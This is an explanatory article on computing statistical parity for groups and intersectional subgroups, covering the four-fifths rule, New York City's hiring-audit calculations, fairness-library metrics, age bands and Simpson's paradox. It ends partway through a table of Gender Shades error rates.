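# Measuring statistical parity group by group: how subgroup fairness results are computed and what they reveal

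## What is statistical parity, and why measure it group by group?

An automated decision system meets statistical parity, also called demographic parity, when every group of people receives the favourable outcome at the same rate. Suppose an employer uses software to screen job applications from 100 men and 100 women, and the software selects 50 of the men and 40 of the women for an interview. The selection rate, the share of a group that receives the favourable outcome, is 50% for men and 40% for women, so the software does not meet statistical parity. The same condition applies to loans, university places or anything else that a system grants to some people and refuses to others.

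A protected attribute is a personal characteristic, such as sex, age or race, on which law or policy restricts unequal treatment. In this example, it is sex. People who share one value of one protected attribute, such as women, form a group. People who share values of two or more, such as women over 60, form a subgroup, which some researchers call an intersectional group. Splitting the 200 applicants by sex and again at age 60 gives four subgroups, each with its own selection rate, and the figures of 50 and 40 aren't enough to calculate those four rates.

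### The condition and what it ignores

Written formally, statistical parity requires that

P(selected | group a) = P(selected | group b)

for every pair of groups a and b. The vertical bar means "given", so the left side is the probability that the system selects a person, given that the person belongs to group a. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, a page of documentation for an open-source Python library, has an equivalent version in which each group's rate must equal the rate for everyone. In the example the rate for everyone is 90 out of 200, or 45%, and neither men nor women match it. Exact equality is rare with real applicants, so analysts report the size of the gap, either as a difference (10 percentage points here) or as a ratio (0.8).

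Checking statistical parity requires only each applicant's group and whether the system selected them. It doesn't require a true label, which is the record of whether the applicant was in fact suitable. This makes parity easy to check, because an employer rarely learns how the applicants it rejected would have done in the job, and so often has no true labels for them.

The drawback is that the check doesn't account for qualification. Fairlearn's documentation illustrates this with an example from a textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan. A company hires carefully from group A and carelessly from group B, but at the same rate from both, so parity holds exactly. The company still hires more unqualified people from group B, and when they perform badly, the group acquires a poor track record that may count against it in later decisions.

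### The rates that need true labels

Now suppose the employer does have true labels for all 200 applicants, perhaps because a panel of experts has judged each of them. The 100 women divide like this:

| Women | Selected | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable | 30 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 50 |
| Unsuitable | 10 (false positives) | 40 (true negatives) | 50 |

The base rate is the share of a group whose true label is favourable, whatever the system decides. For these women it is 50%. The true positive rate is the share of suitable people the system selects, here 30 out of 50, or 60%. The false positive rate is the share of unsuitable people it selects, here 10 out of 50, or 20%. If the men also have a base rate of 50%, and the screener selects 40 of the 50 suitable men and 10 of the 50 unsuitable ones, their true positive rate is 80% and their false positive rate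 is 20%.

The common fairness criteria differ in which of these figures they compare:

- Statistical parity compares selection rates, which are 40% for women and 50% for men.
- Equal opportunity compares true positive rates, 60% against 80%.
- Equalized odds compares true positive rates and false positive rates together, so this screener fails on the first and passes on the second.
- Equal calibration, for a yes-or-no decision, compares how often the decision proves right: 75% of the selected women are suitable and 80% of the selected men, with a similar comparison for the people rejected.

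A screener that makes no mistakes can produce the same selection rates. Suppose 50 of the men and 40 of the women are suitable, and the screener selects exactly those people. The parity gap is the same as in the earlier case, where the screener turned away 20 suitable women and 10 suitable men. *Group Fairness Metrics*, a chapter of an online text with worked code, concludes that even a perfect classifier cannot satisfy statistical parity when base rates differ. Whether this counts against parity or against the labels depends on how much one trusts the labels, which may record past discrimination.

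A short formula connects the four rates:

selection rate = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

For the women in the table, this gives 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. A gap in selection rates can come from any of the three quantities on the right, and the selection rates alone are not enough to tell which. The formula also shows why statistical parity and equalized odds usually conflict. If two groups have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate, the gap in their selection rates equals the gap in their base rates multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates. That product is zero only if the base rates match or if the system selects suitable and unsuitable people equally often, which would make it useless for screening.

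### Disaggregated evaluation

Disaggregated evaluation means computing a measure separately for each group or subgroup instead of once for everyone. *Group Fairness Metrics* has an example with invented hiring data, in which a simple statistical model decides on 1,200 applicants and selects 19% of them. Broken down by gender, the results look like this (the base rates follow from the other columns by the formula above):

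| | Selection rate | Base rate | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 22.6% | 22.6% | 81.1% | 5.5% |
| Women | 14.9% | 15.5% | 73.9% | 4.0% |
| Non-binary applicants | 10.8% | 13.7% | 64.3% | 2.3% |

The overall selection rate of 19% doesn't match the rate for any of the three groups. The model selects men at about twice the rate of non-binary applicants. Part of that gap was already in the labels, since the base rates differ. The model widens it by missing a larger share of suitable applicants among women and non-binary people than among men. The largest gap alone, 12 percentage points, doesn't show which groups it lies between or how it arose. *Group Fairness Metrics* therefore recommends the full table for exploring results by hand, and reserves one-number summaries for routine monitoring and tuning models.

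Measuring outcomes group by group is older than the term "statistical parity". After the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, researchers argued for more than a decade about how to tell whether a test was fair to different groups, and the debate had largely died down by the end of the 1970s. Federal guidelines from 1978 call on employers to keep selection records by sex and by a list of racial and ethnic groups. The guidelines appear in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), in the part belonging to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces federal law against job discrimination. Computer scientists began studying the subject in large numbers only after 2016. In a well-known 2018 study, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classify gender from photographs, broke down the errors by skin tone and sex, and found all three least accurate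 on darker-skinned women.

### The four-fifths rule

The most widely used threshold for a parity gap also comes from the 1978 guidelines. Raghavan and Kim recount the history in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*. The 1964 Act outlawed discrimination in employment, but many employers used tests that did not mention race but still had unequal effects on hiring. Federal agencies gave employers differing guidance about such tests until 1978, when they agreed on the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the guidelines, a procedure with an "adverse impact" on a race, sex or ethnic group counts as discriminatory unless the employer can justify it, usually with a technical study showing that it relates to the job. Because those studies are expensive, employers cared a great deal about how large a disparity counted as adverse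 impact.

The agencies set the threshold at four-fifths, a figure that California's fair employment commission had published in 1972. The EEOC's *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979) sets out the calculation. Each group's selection rate is the number of people selected divided by the number who applied. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest group's rate, and a ratio below 0.8 indicates adverse impact. In the agencies' example, an employer hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. The impact ratios for the last three groups are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, and only the 0.75 indicates adverse impact, because 0.80 is not below the threshold. The women in the opening example also have a ratio of exactly 0.80 (40% divided by 50%). If the screener had passed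 39 women instead of 40, the ratio would have been 0.78.

The agencies called this threshold a "rule of thumb" for keeping their attention on serious discrepancies, and said it was not a legal definition. The guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. A smaller gap may still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged some groups from applying. A larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers, or if a special recruiting drive has made the pool of applicants unusual.

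Courts have also been reluctant to adopt the rule as a test. A plaintiff who challenges a hiring practice for its unequal effects must first produce enough evidence to require the employer to respond, and Raghavan and Kim conclude from the case law that a ratio below four-fifths is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. Judges have often preferred tests of statistical significance, which estimate how easily chance alone could have produced the gap. Raghavan and Kim give the example of two firms that each hire 30% of male and 20% of female applicants, a ratio of 0.67. One firm has 100 applicants of each sex and the other has 10, so the small firm hires three men and two women. If it had hired one more woman and one fewer man, its hiring would have counted as adverse impact against men under the rule.

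The guidelines do not apply to employers' duties under the federal laws on age and disability discrimination, or require anyone to compare subgroups such as Black women and white men. The agencies reasoned in 1979 that a neutral, objective procedure with no adverse impact on any race or sex was unlikely to have one on a combination of the two, but added that the apparent exclusion of a subgroup might suggest discrimination.

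The guidelines' official standing is now in doubt. In June 2026 the US Justice Department advised the EEOC that they are unconstitutional. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that they hold employers liable for unequal results without regard to likely intent, and so press employers to make decisions by race to avoid liability. The federal government's personnel office then removed references to the guidelines from its own regulations, effective 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*, which expects little practical effect on private employers. The EEOC has sent its own withdrawal of the guidelines to the White House for review, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports. The National Law Review notes that the agency projected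 final action for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, but had issued no final rule at the time of writing. Withdrawal would not change Title VII itself, which Congress amended in 1991 to include claims based on unequal effects.

### From employment law to machine learning

Some machine-learning researchers looking for a definition of fairness took the four-fifths ratio from the law. As Raghavan and Kim describe, ordinary training searches for the model that makes the most accurate predictions, and enforcing the four-fifths rule limits that search to models whose ratio of selection rates is at least 0.8. A court compares selection rates to examine what a procedure has already done to real applicants, whereas a developer who builds the ratio into training uses it as a target. Companies that sell hiring software often reach the target by hand. They test a model, remove the data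 that contribute to a gap in selection rates, rebuild the model, and repeat until it passes. Raghavan and Kim worry that a firm can reduce its legal risk this way without finding out why the gap arose.

Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, object to borrowing the rule from employment law. They argue that the field took one part of the law on unequal effects, renamed it the "disparate impact" metric, and built it into popular fairness software without its legal qualifications. Fairlearn includes a function that computes the ratio, but its documentation endorses the criticism and states that the threshold "has no validity" outside US federal employment law. The objection applies to the cut-off and its apparent legal authority, and comparing selection rates between groups remains a sound way to describe what a system does, with or without a threshold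 of 0.8.

A developer who wants to narrow a gap can apply a mitigation method before, during or after training. Methods used before training alter or reweight the data. Those used during training add a fairness condition to the model's objective, and those used afterwards adjust the finished model's scores or cut-offs.

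## How is statistical parity computed for gender, age and other attributes?

To compute selection rates, the analyst must first decide what counts as selection and who belongs to which group. Each group's rate is the number of its members selected divided by its size. The analyst must then choose how to compare the rates. The four-fifths rule divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate, but fairness software often uses other comparisons.

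### The favourable outcome

The calculation requires a yes-or-no outcome for each person, and the analyst has to know which outcome is the good one. Software can obscure this, because a "positive" prediction is whichever outcome the model is built to detect, even if it is bad for the person. Oracle Guardian AI's *Fairness Metrics*, the user guide to a Python library, distinguishes "assistive" models, which are used to identify people who will be given something, such as an interview, from "punitive" ones, which are used to identify people who will be treated worse, such as high-risk loan applicants.

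COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, is punitive in this sense. *Measuring Group Fairness*, a tutorial with worked code, counts defendants who score 5 or more out of 10 as selected, and reports a "selection rate" of 57.6% for African-American defendants in one Florida county. A low score is the favourable outcome, so their selection rate in the usual sense is 42.4%.

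COMPAS also shows that someone has to choose a cut-off for any system that outputs scores. The tutorial uses 5, where the developer's "medium" risk band begins. A cut-off of 8, where "high" begins, would give different rates from the same scores. When a tool will be used to make decisions, the relevant cut-off is the one the decision-maker applies.

New York City's rule for auditing automated hiring tools uses the median score in place of a fixed cut-off, which an employer may not have. A group's "scoring rate" is the share of its members who score above the median for the whole sample. In an example in *The Rules of the City of New York*, a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". The scoring rate is 54.3% for men (50 of 92) and 44.7% for women (34 of 76), so the women's impact ratio is 0.82. If an employer interviews only the top tenth of applicants, the gap at that cut-off could be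 much larger than at the median.

Fairlearn has a stricter condition for scores, which requires the groups to match at every possible cut-off z:

P(score ≥ z | group a) = P(score ≥ z)

Its documentation also mentions comparing average scores, which is simpler but can miss large differences between groups. If everyone in one group scores 50, while half of a second group score 20 and half score 80, both averages are 50. At a cut-off of 60, nobody in the first group passes, but half of the second group do.

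### Assigning people to groups

The categories usually come from an existing form. New York City uses those in the EEO-1, a federal report on the sex and race of employers' workforces, which the EEOC (2026) proposed in July to abolish. They cover two sexes, seven categories of race and ethnicity, and the 14 combinations of the two. Age isn't included, so an audit can meet the city's requirements without examining it.

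When an attribute has many categories, some tend to be very small, and analysts often merge them. The COMPAS data in *Measuring Group Fairness* include 31 Asian and 11 Native American defendants. The tool rates 7 of the Asian defendants (23%) and 8 of the Native American defendants (73%) as medium or high risk. Merging the two groups gives a rate of 36%, close to the 33% for white defendants, which hides both the low rate and the high one. The tutorial advises merging groups only where the analyst can assume that they have similar characteristics, especially in the discrimination they face.

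Some people have no recorded category. In New York's main example, the tool assessed 250 people whose sex or race was unknown, nearly 9% of everyone assessed. The auditor leaves them out of every rate, but the rule requires the auditor to publish how many there are.

### New York's worked example

The main example in *The Rules of the City of New York* is a tool that screens résumés. It selects 667 of 1,390 men (48.0%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47.0%), which gives women an impact ratio of 0.979. Among racial and ethnic groups, white applicants have the highest selection rate, at 412 of 797 (51.7%), and Black applicants have the lowest, at 170 of 390 (43.6%), which gives Black applicants an impact ratio of 0.84.

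The rule then requires the same calculation for sex and race together. Every ratio below compares a subgroup with white men, who have the highest rate of the 14:

| | Men selected | Rate | Impact ratio | Women selected | Rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic or Latino | 90 of 205 | 43.9% | 0.841 | 82 of 190 | 43.2% | 0.827 |
| White | 215 of 412 | 52.2% | 1.000 | 197 of 385 | 51.2% | 0.981 |
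| Black | 95 of 226 | 42.0% | 0.806 | 75 of 164 | 45.7% | 0.876 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 37 of 87 | 42.5% | 0.815 | 15 of 32 | 46.9% | 0.898 |
| Asian | 167 of 321 | 52.0% | 0.997 | 135 of 295 | 45.8% | 0.877 |
| Native American or Alaska Native | 11 of 24 | 45.8% | 0.878 | 7 of 17 | 41.2% | 0.789 |
| Two or more races | 52 of 115 | 45.2% | 0.866 | 44 of 98 | 44.9% | 0.860 |

The lowest ratio is now 0.789, for Native American women, and it is the only one in the example under four-fifths. One more selection among those 17 women would have raised it to 0.90. The city's rule sets no pass mark, but readers of an audit are likely to have the four-fifths threshold in mind.

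An auditor could leave this ratio out, because the rule allows auditors to exclude any category with less than 2% of the data, which here means fewer than 52 people. Native American men, Native American women and Pacific Islander women are all below that size. Without them, the lowest ratio is 0.806, for Black men, which is above four-fifths. The auditor would still have to justify the exclusion and publish each excluded category's size and selection rate, so a reader could calculate the missing ratio.

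The city's figures are slightly inconsistent. The race table covers 2,584 people, while the sex table and the combined table each cover 2,571. The whole discrepancy is in the Hispanic figures, which are 204 selected out of 408 in the race table and 172 out of 395 in the combined table. Leaving out 13 people can't explain this, because the number selected differs by 32. With the combined table's counts, the Hispanic selection rate drops from 50% to 43.5% and the impact ratio from 0.97 to 0.84, about the same as for Black applicants. The error has no consequences here because the figures are illustrative, but the same check takes a minute on a real audit.

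### Choosing what to compare with

Once each group has a rate, the analyst compares it with a reference rate, by subtraction or by division:

statistical parity difference = group's rate − reference rate

ratio = group's rate ÷ reference rate

There are four common references, and New York's "culture fit" example separates them well. Asian women do worst in it, with 3 of 12 scoring above the median, or 25%. Their gap depends heavily on the reference:

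| Reference | Reference rate | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named privileged group (here white men) | 35.0% | −10.0 points | 0.71 |
| The best-off subgroup (here Hispanic men) | 75.0% | −50.0 points | 0.33 |
| Everyone except Asian women | 51.9% | −26.9 points | 0.48 |
| All 168 applicants | 50.0% | −25.0 points | 0.50 |

A named reference group stays the same across audits, so results are easy to compare over time. But the analyst must assume in advance which group is privileged, and in this example white men have the second-lowest rate of the 14 subgroups. Using the best-off subgroup avoids that assumption, but its rate may be based on very few people. Here Hispanic men (16 members) and Pacific Islander men (4 members) tie for the highest rate, at 75%.

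Comparing a group with everyone else needs no favoured group, though the reference shifts slightly for each group in turn. The whole population is a fixed reference, but each group is part of it, and this shrinks the gap:

gap from the whole population = (1 − group's share of the population) × gap from everyone else

Measuring the gap from the whole population instead of from everyone else makes little difference for Asian women, who are 7% of the applicants. But for a group that makes up 90% of applicants, the gap from the whole population is a tenth of the gap from everyone else.

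*Measuring and Mitigating Bias for Tabular Datasets with Multiple Protected Attributes* (Duong and Conrad, 2024) adds an external reference rate for datasets that contain only one group. For example, if a company has historically accepted 50% of applicants and a new model accepts 60% of the group, the group's acceptance rate is 10 percentage points above the expected rate.

### Turning many gaps into one score

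The 14 subgroups in the résumé example form 91 possible pairs. Software usually condenses these comparisons into a single number, but the method varies by library. Fairlearn subtracts the lowest selection rate from the highest, and a separate function divides the lowest by the highest. AIF360, an open-source toolkit first developed at IBM, subtracts the rate of a named privileged group from that of the unprivileged group and keeps the sign. Oracle Guardian AI's *Fairness*, the library's reference documentation, describes a default that averages the absolute differences between each subgroup's rate and the rate for everyone else.

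Applying the documented formulas to the résumé example gives these scores:

| Method | By sex | By sex and race |
|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn: highest rate minus lowest | 0.010 | 0.110 |
| Fairlearn: lowest rate divided by highest | 0.979 | 0.789 |
| AIF360: everyone else minus men, or minus white men | −0.010 | −0.055 |
| Oracle Guardian AI default: mean gap from everyone else | 0.010 | 0.038 |
| Oracle Guardian AI option: largest gap from everyone else | 0.010 | 0.064 |

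The difference measures differ only in sign when there are two groups, but with 14 subgroups they could give 0.110 or 0.038 for the same tool and applicants, depending on the formula. Two published scores are therefore comparable only if they were calculated with the same formula on the same set of groups.

The mean is low because most of the subgroups are close to the average, and adding more such subgroups would lower it further without helping anyone. It also gives the 17 Native American women the same weight as the 412 white men. The maximum shows the worst gap but not the others. Duong and Conrad allow either the maximum or the sum of all the pairwise gaps, and note that an earlier researcher, Indrė Žliobaitė, recommended the maximum after discussions with legal experts. The sum, which is 3.70 in the résumé example, is hard to interpret because it grows with the number of pairs even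 if the typical gap stays the same.

Duong and Conrad also distinguish two ways of handling several attributes. An analyst can compare groups defined by combinations of attributes, as New York does, or find the largest gap within each attribute and take the largest of those. For the résumé tool, the first method gives 0.110 and the second gives 0.081, which is the gap between white and Black applicants.

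Absolute values hide whether a group is above or below the others. White men are 5.5 points above everyone else and Native American women are 6.4 points below, and both gaps increase the Guardian AI average. Averaging the signed differences would be worse because positive and negative gaps can cancel. They always cancel to exactly zero if the analyst measures each group against the whole population and weights it by size. AIF360 keeps the sign by comparing only two groups at a time, so an analyst with a seven-category attribute has to pool categories or run a series of comparisons. Its function also returns the difference in base rates if the user supplies only true labels, so the same metric name can describe either the model or the data.

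The choice between difference and ratio matters most when selection is rare. The résumé tool's selection rates for men and women differ by one percentage point, and their ratio is 0.979. If the tool had selected 2% of men and 1% of women, the difference would still be one point, but men would be selected at twice the rate of women.

A ratio also depends on which outcome is counted, while the size of a difference doesn't. The tool rejects 58.8% of Native American women and 47.8% of white men, the same 11-point gap as for selection rates. But dividing the lower rejection rate by the higher gives 0.813, which is above four-fifths, while the same calculation for selection rates gives 0.789, which is below it. Oracle Guardian AI inverts any ratio below 1, so a four-fifths ratio appears as 1.25.

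Writers can easily confuse the two measures. The Oracle Guardian AI user guide uses census data on whether people earn more than $50,000, and finds a difference of 0.20 between men and women in the true labels. It describes this as men having "20% more" high-income labels, but the difference is 20 percentage points. The guide also cites a score of 0.33 to conclude that a model amplified the gap, although its own code prints a score of 0.18.

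### Age

Sex and race are usually recorded as categories, but age is a number that changes over time. The analyst has to choose a date on which to measure it, such as the day of application, and then divide people into age groups. The usual cutoff in US employment is 40, because the federal Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects people aged 40 and over, so a 41-year-old and a 64-year-old fall in the same group.

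Suppose that a screening tool selects 80 of 200 applicants under 40, and 80 of 200 applicants aged 40 or over. Both rates are 40%, so the difference is zero and the ratio is 1. Narrower bands could give the following picture:

| Age | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 100 | 38 | 38% |
| 30–39 | 100 | 42 | 42% |
| 40–49 | 100 | 54 | 54% |
| 50–59 | 60 | 20 | 33% |
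| 60 and over | 40 | 6 | 15% |

The tool favours people in their forties, and their high rate exactly offsets the low rates of the two oldest bands. Splitting the same applicants and decisions at age 50 reveals a gap, with rates of 44.7% below that age and 26% above it, a ratio of 0.58. With all five age bands, the lowest rate divided by the highest is 0.28.

The Third Circuit's *Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works, LLC* (2017) concerned a gap of this kind. The company had dismissed about 100 salaried employees in March 2009, and several who were over 50 sued. They argued that the dismissals fell more heavily on people of 50 and over, and that including workers in their forties, who were favoured, would hide the disparity. The federal appeals court allowed them to measure the effect on workers of 50 and over separately, because the Age Discrimination in Employment Act bans discrimination based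 on age and uses the age of 40 only to define who is protected.

K&L Gates' *Third Circuit Recognizes Disparate Impact Age Claim for 50-and-Older Subgroup of Employees* notes that three other appeals courts, the Second, Sixth and Eighth Circuits, had already ruled against such comparisons. Those rulings affect which comparisons can support a claim in court, but an analyst who wants to know how a tool treats older people still has good reason to use narrower age bands.

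An analyst who tries age cutoffs of 45, 50, 55 and 60 and reports only the largest gap is more likely to report one that arose by chance. The employees' statistician in *Karlo* had not applied a standard correction for testing several bands, and the Third Circuit sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether the analysis was still reliable. Fixing the bands before seeing the outcomes, and reporting the results for all of them, removes much of this risk.

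Another option is to calculate the correlation between age and selection instead of using bands. Duong and Conrad list several versions, and warn that a correlation of zero doesn't mean the two are unrelated. If a tool selects 20% of applicants in their twenties, 60% of those in their thirties and 20% of those in their forties, with equal numbers in each band and ages spread evenly, the usual (Pearson) correlation is zero because the rise and the fall cancel. Correlation works well for a steady decline with age but poorly for a peak in the middle, so it is safer to look at the rates by band as well.

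### True and false positive rates

The same procedure works for error rates, except that the analyst splits each group by true label before counting. The analyst then chooses a reference and summary as before.

The Fairlearn documentation includes a small invented dataset of 18 people in three groups. Counting through it by hand gives these results:

| Group | Selection rate | True positive rate | False positive rate |
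|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 2 (50%) | 2 of 2 (100%) |
| b | 3 of 6 (50%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 0 of 1 (0%) |
| c | 4 of 8 (50%) | 2 of 5 (40%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |

Groups b and c have identical selection rates, but the model selects more of the suitable people in b and more of the unsuitable people in c. Group a has the highest selection rate but not the highest true positive rate.

Equalized odds compares two rates, so a single score requires a rule for combining them. Fairlearn calculates the largest gap in true positive rates (0.2 here) and the largest gap in false positive rates (1.0), and returns the larger. The equalized odds score is therefore 1.0, the worst possible, while the parity difference is 0.25. The 1.0 depends on three people, the two unsuitable members of group a and the one in group b. If group b had no unsuitable members, its false positive rate would be undefined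 because the calculation would divide by zero.

Oracle Guardian AI compares each subgroup's true and false positive rates with everyone else's and averages the absolute gaps by default, as it does for selection rates. In the census example in its user guide, the equalized odds score is 0.12 by sex and 0.20 by sex and race together. Each added attribute divides people into smaller subgroups, and true and false positive rates also require splitting each subgroup by true label, so the samples become too small for these rates sooner than for selection rates.

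## How can a system look fair overall and still disadvantage a subgroup?

A group's selection rate is the average of its subgroups' rates, weighted by the size of each subgroup. Different subgroup rates can produce the same average, so a system can select men and women at equal rates while selecting older and younger women, or Black and white women, at very different rates.

### Dilution

Suppose a screening tool selects 50% of men and 50% of women, and women over 60 make up 5% of the women. The tool could be selecting 20% of the women over 60 and 51.6% of the other women:

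0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 51.6% ≈ 50%

A subgroup with a lower selection rate reduces its group's rate by its share of the group multiplied by the gap between its rate and that of the other members. Here that is 5% of 31.6 points, or 1.6 points. Even if the tool rejected every woman over 60, the rate for all women would be 49%, and women's impact ratio would be 0.98. If a tool selects the rest of a group at the same rate as the most-selected group, it can reject a fifth of the group and still satisfy the four-fifths rule.

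Selection rates also leave out people who never enter the pool. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited Barcelona's public employment agency, whose staff use a commercial platform to find candidates and draw up shortlists for employers. The roughly 497,000 records, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy, included nobody aged 55 or over, although that age group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. Galdón-Clavell found this gap by comparing the pool with official labour statistics. Dividing the records into smaller subgroups would not have revealed it, because a group with no members has no selection rate.

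### Cancellation across attributes

Dilution hides only small subgroups, but opposite gaps can hide each other at any size. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a population divided equally by sex and race, and a classifier that selects exactly the Black men and the white women:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
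| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The classifier satisfies statistical parity by sex and by race, yet its treatment of the four subgroups could not be more unequal.

If four subgroups are equal in size, parity by sex and by race together require Black men to have the same selection rate as white women, and Black women the same rate as white men. The gap between those two rates can be any size. For example, a tool could select 60% of Black men and white women but 40% of Black women and white men, and the lowest impact ratio would be 0.67.

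Checking every pair of attributes can also miss disparities. Suppose the tool selects all Black men and white women among people under 40, all Black women and white men among people aged 40 or over, and no one else. Every combination of two attributes, such as Black men of all ages or women under 40 of both races, has a selection rate of 50%, but each of the eight subgroups defined by all three attributes has a rate of 0% or 100%.

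Real systems are unlikely to produce such neat patterns, but Kearns and colleagues found similar violations when they applied standard machine learning methods to real datasets. They propose requiring approximate parity across a very large family of subgroups.

A related problem arose in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, a case cited in *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024). Five Black women sued over a seniority system that worked against Black women hired after 1970. The evidence showed no discrimination against women as a whole, and the court would not let the plaintiffs sue specifically on behalf of Black women.

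### Simpson's paradox

Pooling decisions from several departments, jobs or employers can also mislead. If a larger share of one group applies to the more selective ones, pooling can create a gap in selection rates, remove one or reverse it. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

The best-known example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (1975), analysed 12,763 applications for the autumn of 1973. The university admitted 3,738 of 8,442 men (44.3%) and 1,494 of 4,321 women (34.6%), which gives women an impact ratio of 0.78. If it had admitted the same total number of applicants, but men and women at equal rates, it would have admitted about 277 more women.

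Departments made most of the admissions decisions, so the researchers looked for the departments responsible. Of the 85 departments they could test, four had admitted significantly fewer women than expected, a shortfall of 26 women in total. Six had admitted significantly fewer men than expected, a shortfall of 64 men.

They then recalculated the figure for the whole campus. For each department, they multiplied the number of women who applied by the department's admission rate for all applicants, and added up the results. This gave an expected total of 1,433 women admitted. The departments had admitted 1,493, so the shortfall of 277 became a surplus of 60.

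Bickel and colleagues explain the reversal with two invented departments:

| | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Machismatics | 200 of 400 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Social warfare | 50 of 150 (33%) | 150 of 450 (33%) |
| Both | 250 of 550 (45%) | 250 of 650 (38%) |

Two departments each treat men and women identically, but most men apply to the easier one and most women to the harder one. Combining the departments' results creates a 7-point gap between men and women that exists in neither department.

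The 1975 paper doesn't print the results for individual departments, but later textbooks give them for six large ones. These figures come from DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions*, with an apparent misprint corrected from 835 to 825 men in major A:

| Major | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men applying | Women applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
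| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |

Women had the higher admission rate in four of the six majors. However, *Fair Enough?* (2023) notes that when the majors are combined, the rates are 44% for men and 30% for women. About half of the men applied to A or B, the two easiest majors to enter, but only 7% of the women did.

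University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* removes the effect of men's and women's choices of major by weighting each major's admission rates by its total number of applicants. The weighted average admission rate is 39% for men and 43% for women. Nearly all of that difference comes from major A, and without it both averages are 33%.

Pooling can also hide a real gap. Suppose one employer selects 80 of 100 men and 180 of 300 women, while a more selective employer selects 120 of 300 men and 20 of 100 women. Women's selection rate is 20 points lower than men's at both employers (60% against 80%, and 20% against 40%). But together the employers select 200 of 400 men and 200 of 400 women, so the pooled rate is 50% for both groups.

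In the Barcelona audit, the aggregate results hid a gap in mid-salary jobs. Galdón-Clavell found no statistically significant difference between men and women in aggregate outcomes, but women's impact ratio for shortlisting in those jobs was 0.786. Combining years can also hide changes, such as the narrowing of the gender gap in shortlisting from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022.

Fairlearn recommends checking parity within finer categories where they exist, but whether the finer comparison is the right one depends on which differences between applicants it is fair to hold fixed. Bickel and colleagues assumed that men and women applying to the same department were equally qualified. They concluded that admissions committees had been fair on the whole, but that upbringing and schooling had steered women towards crowded, poorly funded fields. On that reading, the pooled gap reflected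 a real disadvantage that arose before anyone applied.

### When the summary score hides the gap

Combining results that have been broken down by group into one score can hide gaps again. Bickel and colleagues point out that the department-by-department method used for Berkeley has this weakness. Suppose machismatics admits 250 of its 400 men and 50 of its 200 women, while social warfare admits none of its 150 men and 200 of its 450 women. The number of women admitted is 50 below expected in the first department and 50 above expected in the second, so the campus-wide score is zero even though both departments are heavily biased, in opposite directions.

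Averaging absolute gaps keeps gaps in opposite directions from cancelling out, but the average can still improve when one gap widens. For example, if a mitigation method cuts the gap by sex from 12 points to 4 but widens the gap by race from 6 points to 10, the mean gap falls from 9 points to 7.

*Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar effect in language models trained to be fairer on one attribute. The researchers found no harm to the other attributes when they pooled the results. When they separated the test questions by context, they found significant losses on physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability in the ambiguous questions.

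Weighting gaps by subgroup size can also make a large disadvantage look small. Kearns and colleagues multiply each subgroup's gap from the overall rate by its share of the population, so that very small subgroups don't dominate the result. Suppose a group makes up 10% of applicants and has a selection rate 40 points below the overall rate. Its weighted gap is 4 points, but if it is split into two equal subgroups with the same low rate, each has a weighted gap of only 2 points. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) gives an example in which a subgroup measure of this kind misses a gap of 0.4 on a single attribute. Its method therefore monitors single attributes and subgroups together.

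### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the study that did most to make subgroup breakdowns standard practice, tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that label a photographed face as male or female. It measured error rates, the share of faces each program labelled wrongly, rather than selection rates, so the results don't bear directly on statistical parity. But an overall error rate, like an overall selection rate, is a weighted average of subgroup rates, so it can hide a high error rate in one subgroup.

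Existing collections of test photographs made this worse. In one US government benchmark, darker-skinned women were only 4.4% of the people. The researchers assembled a more balanced set of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, in which darker-skinned women were 21.3%. The programs had these error rates:

| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
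| Women | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
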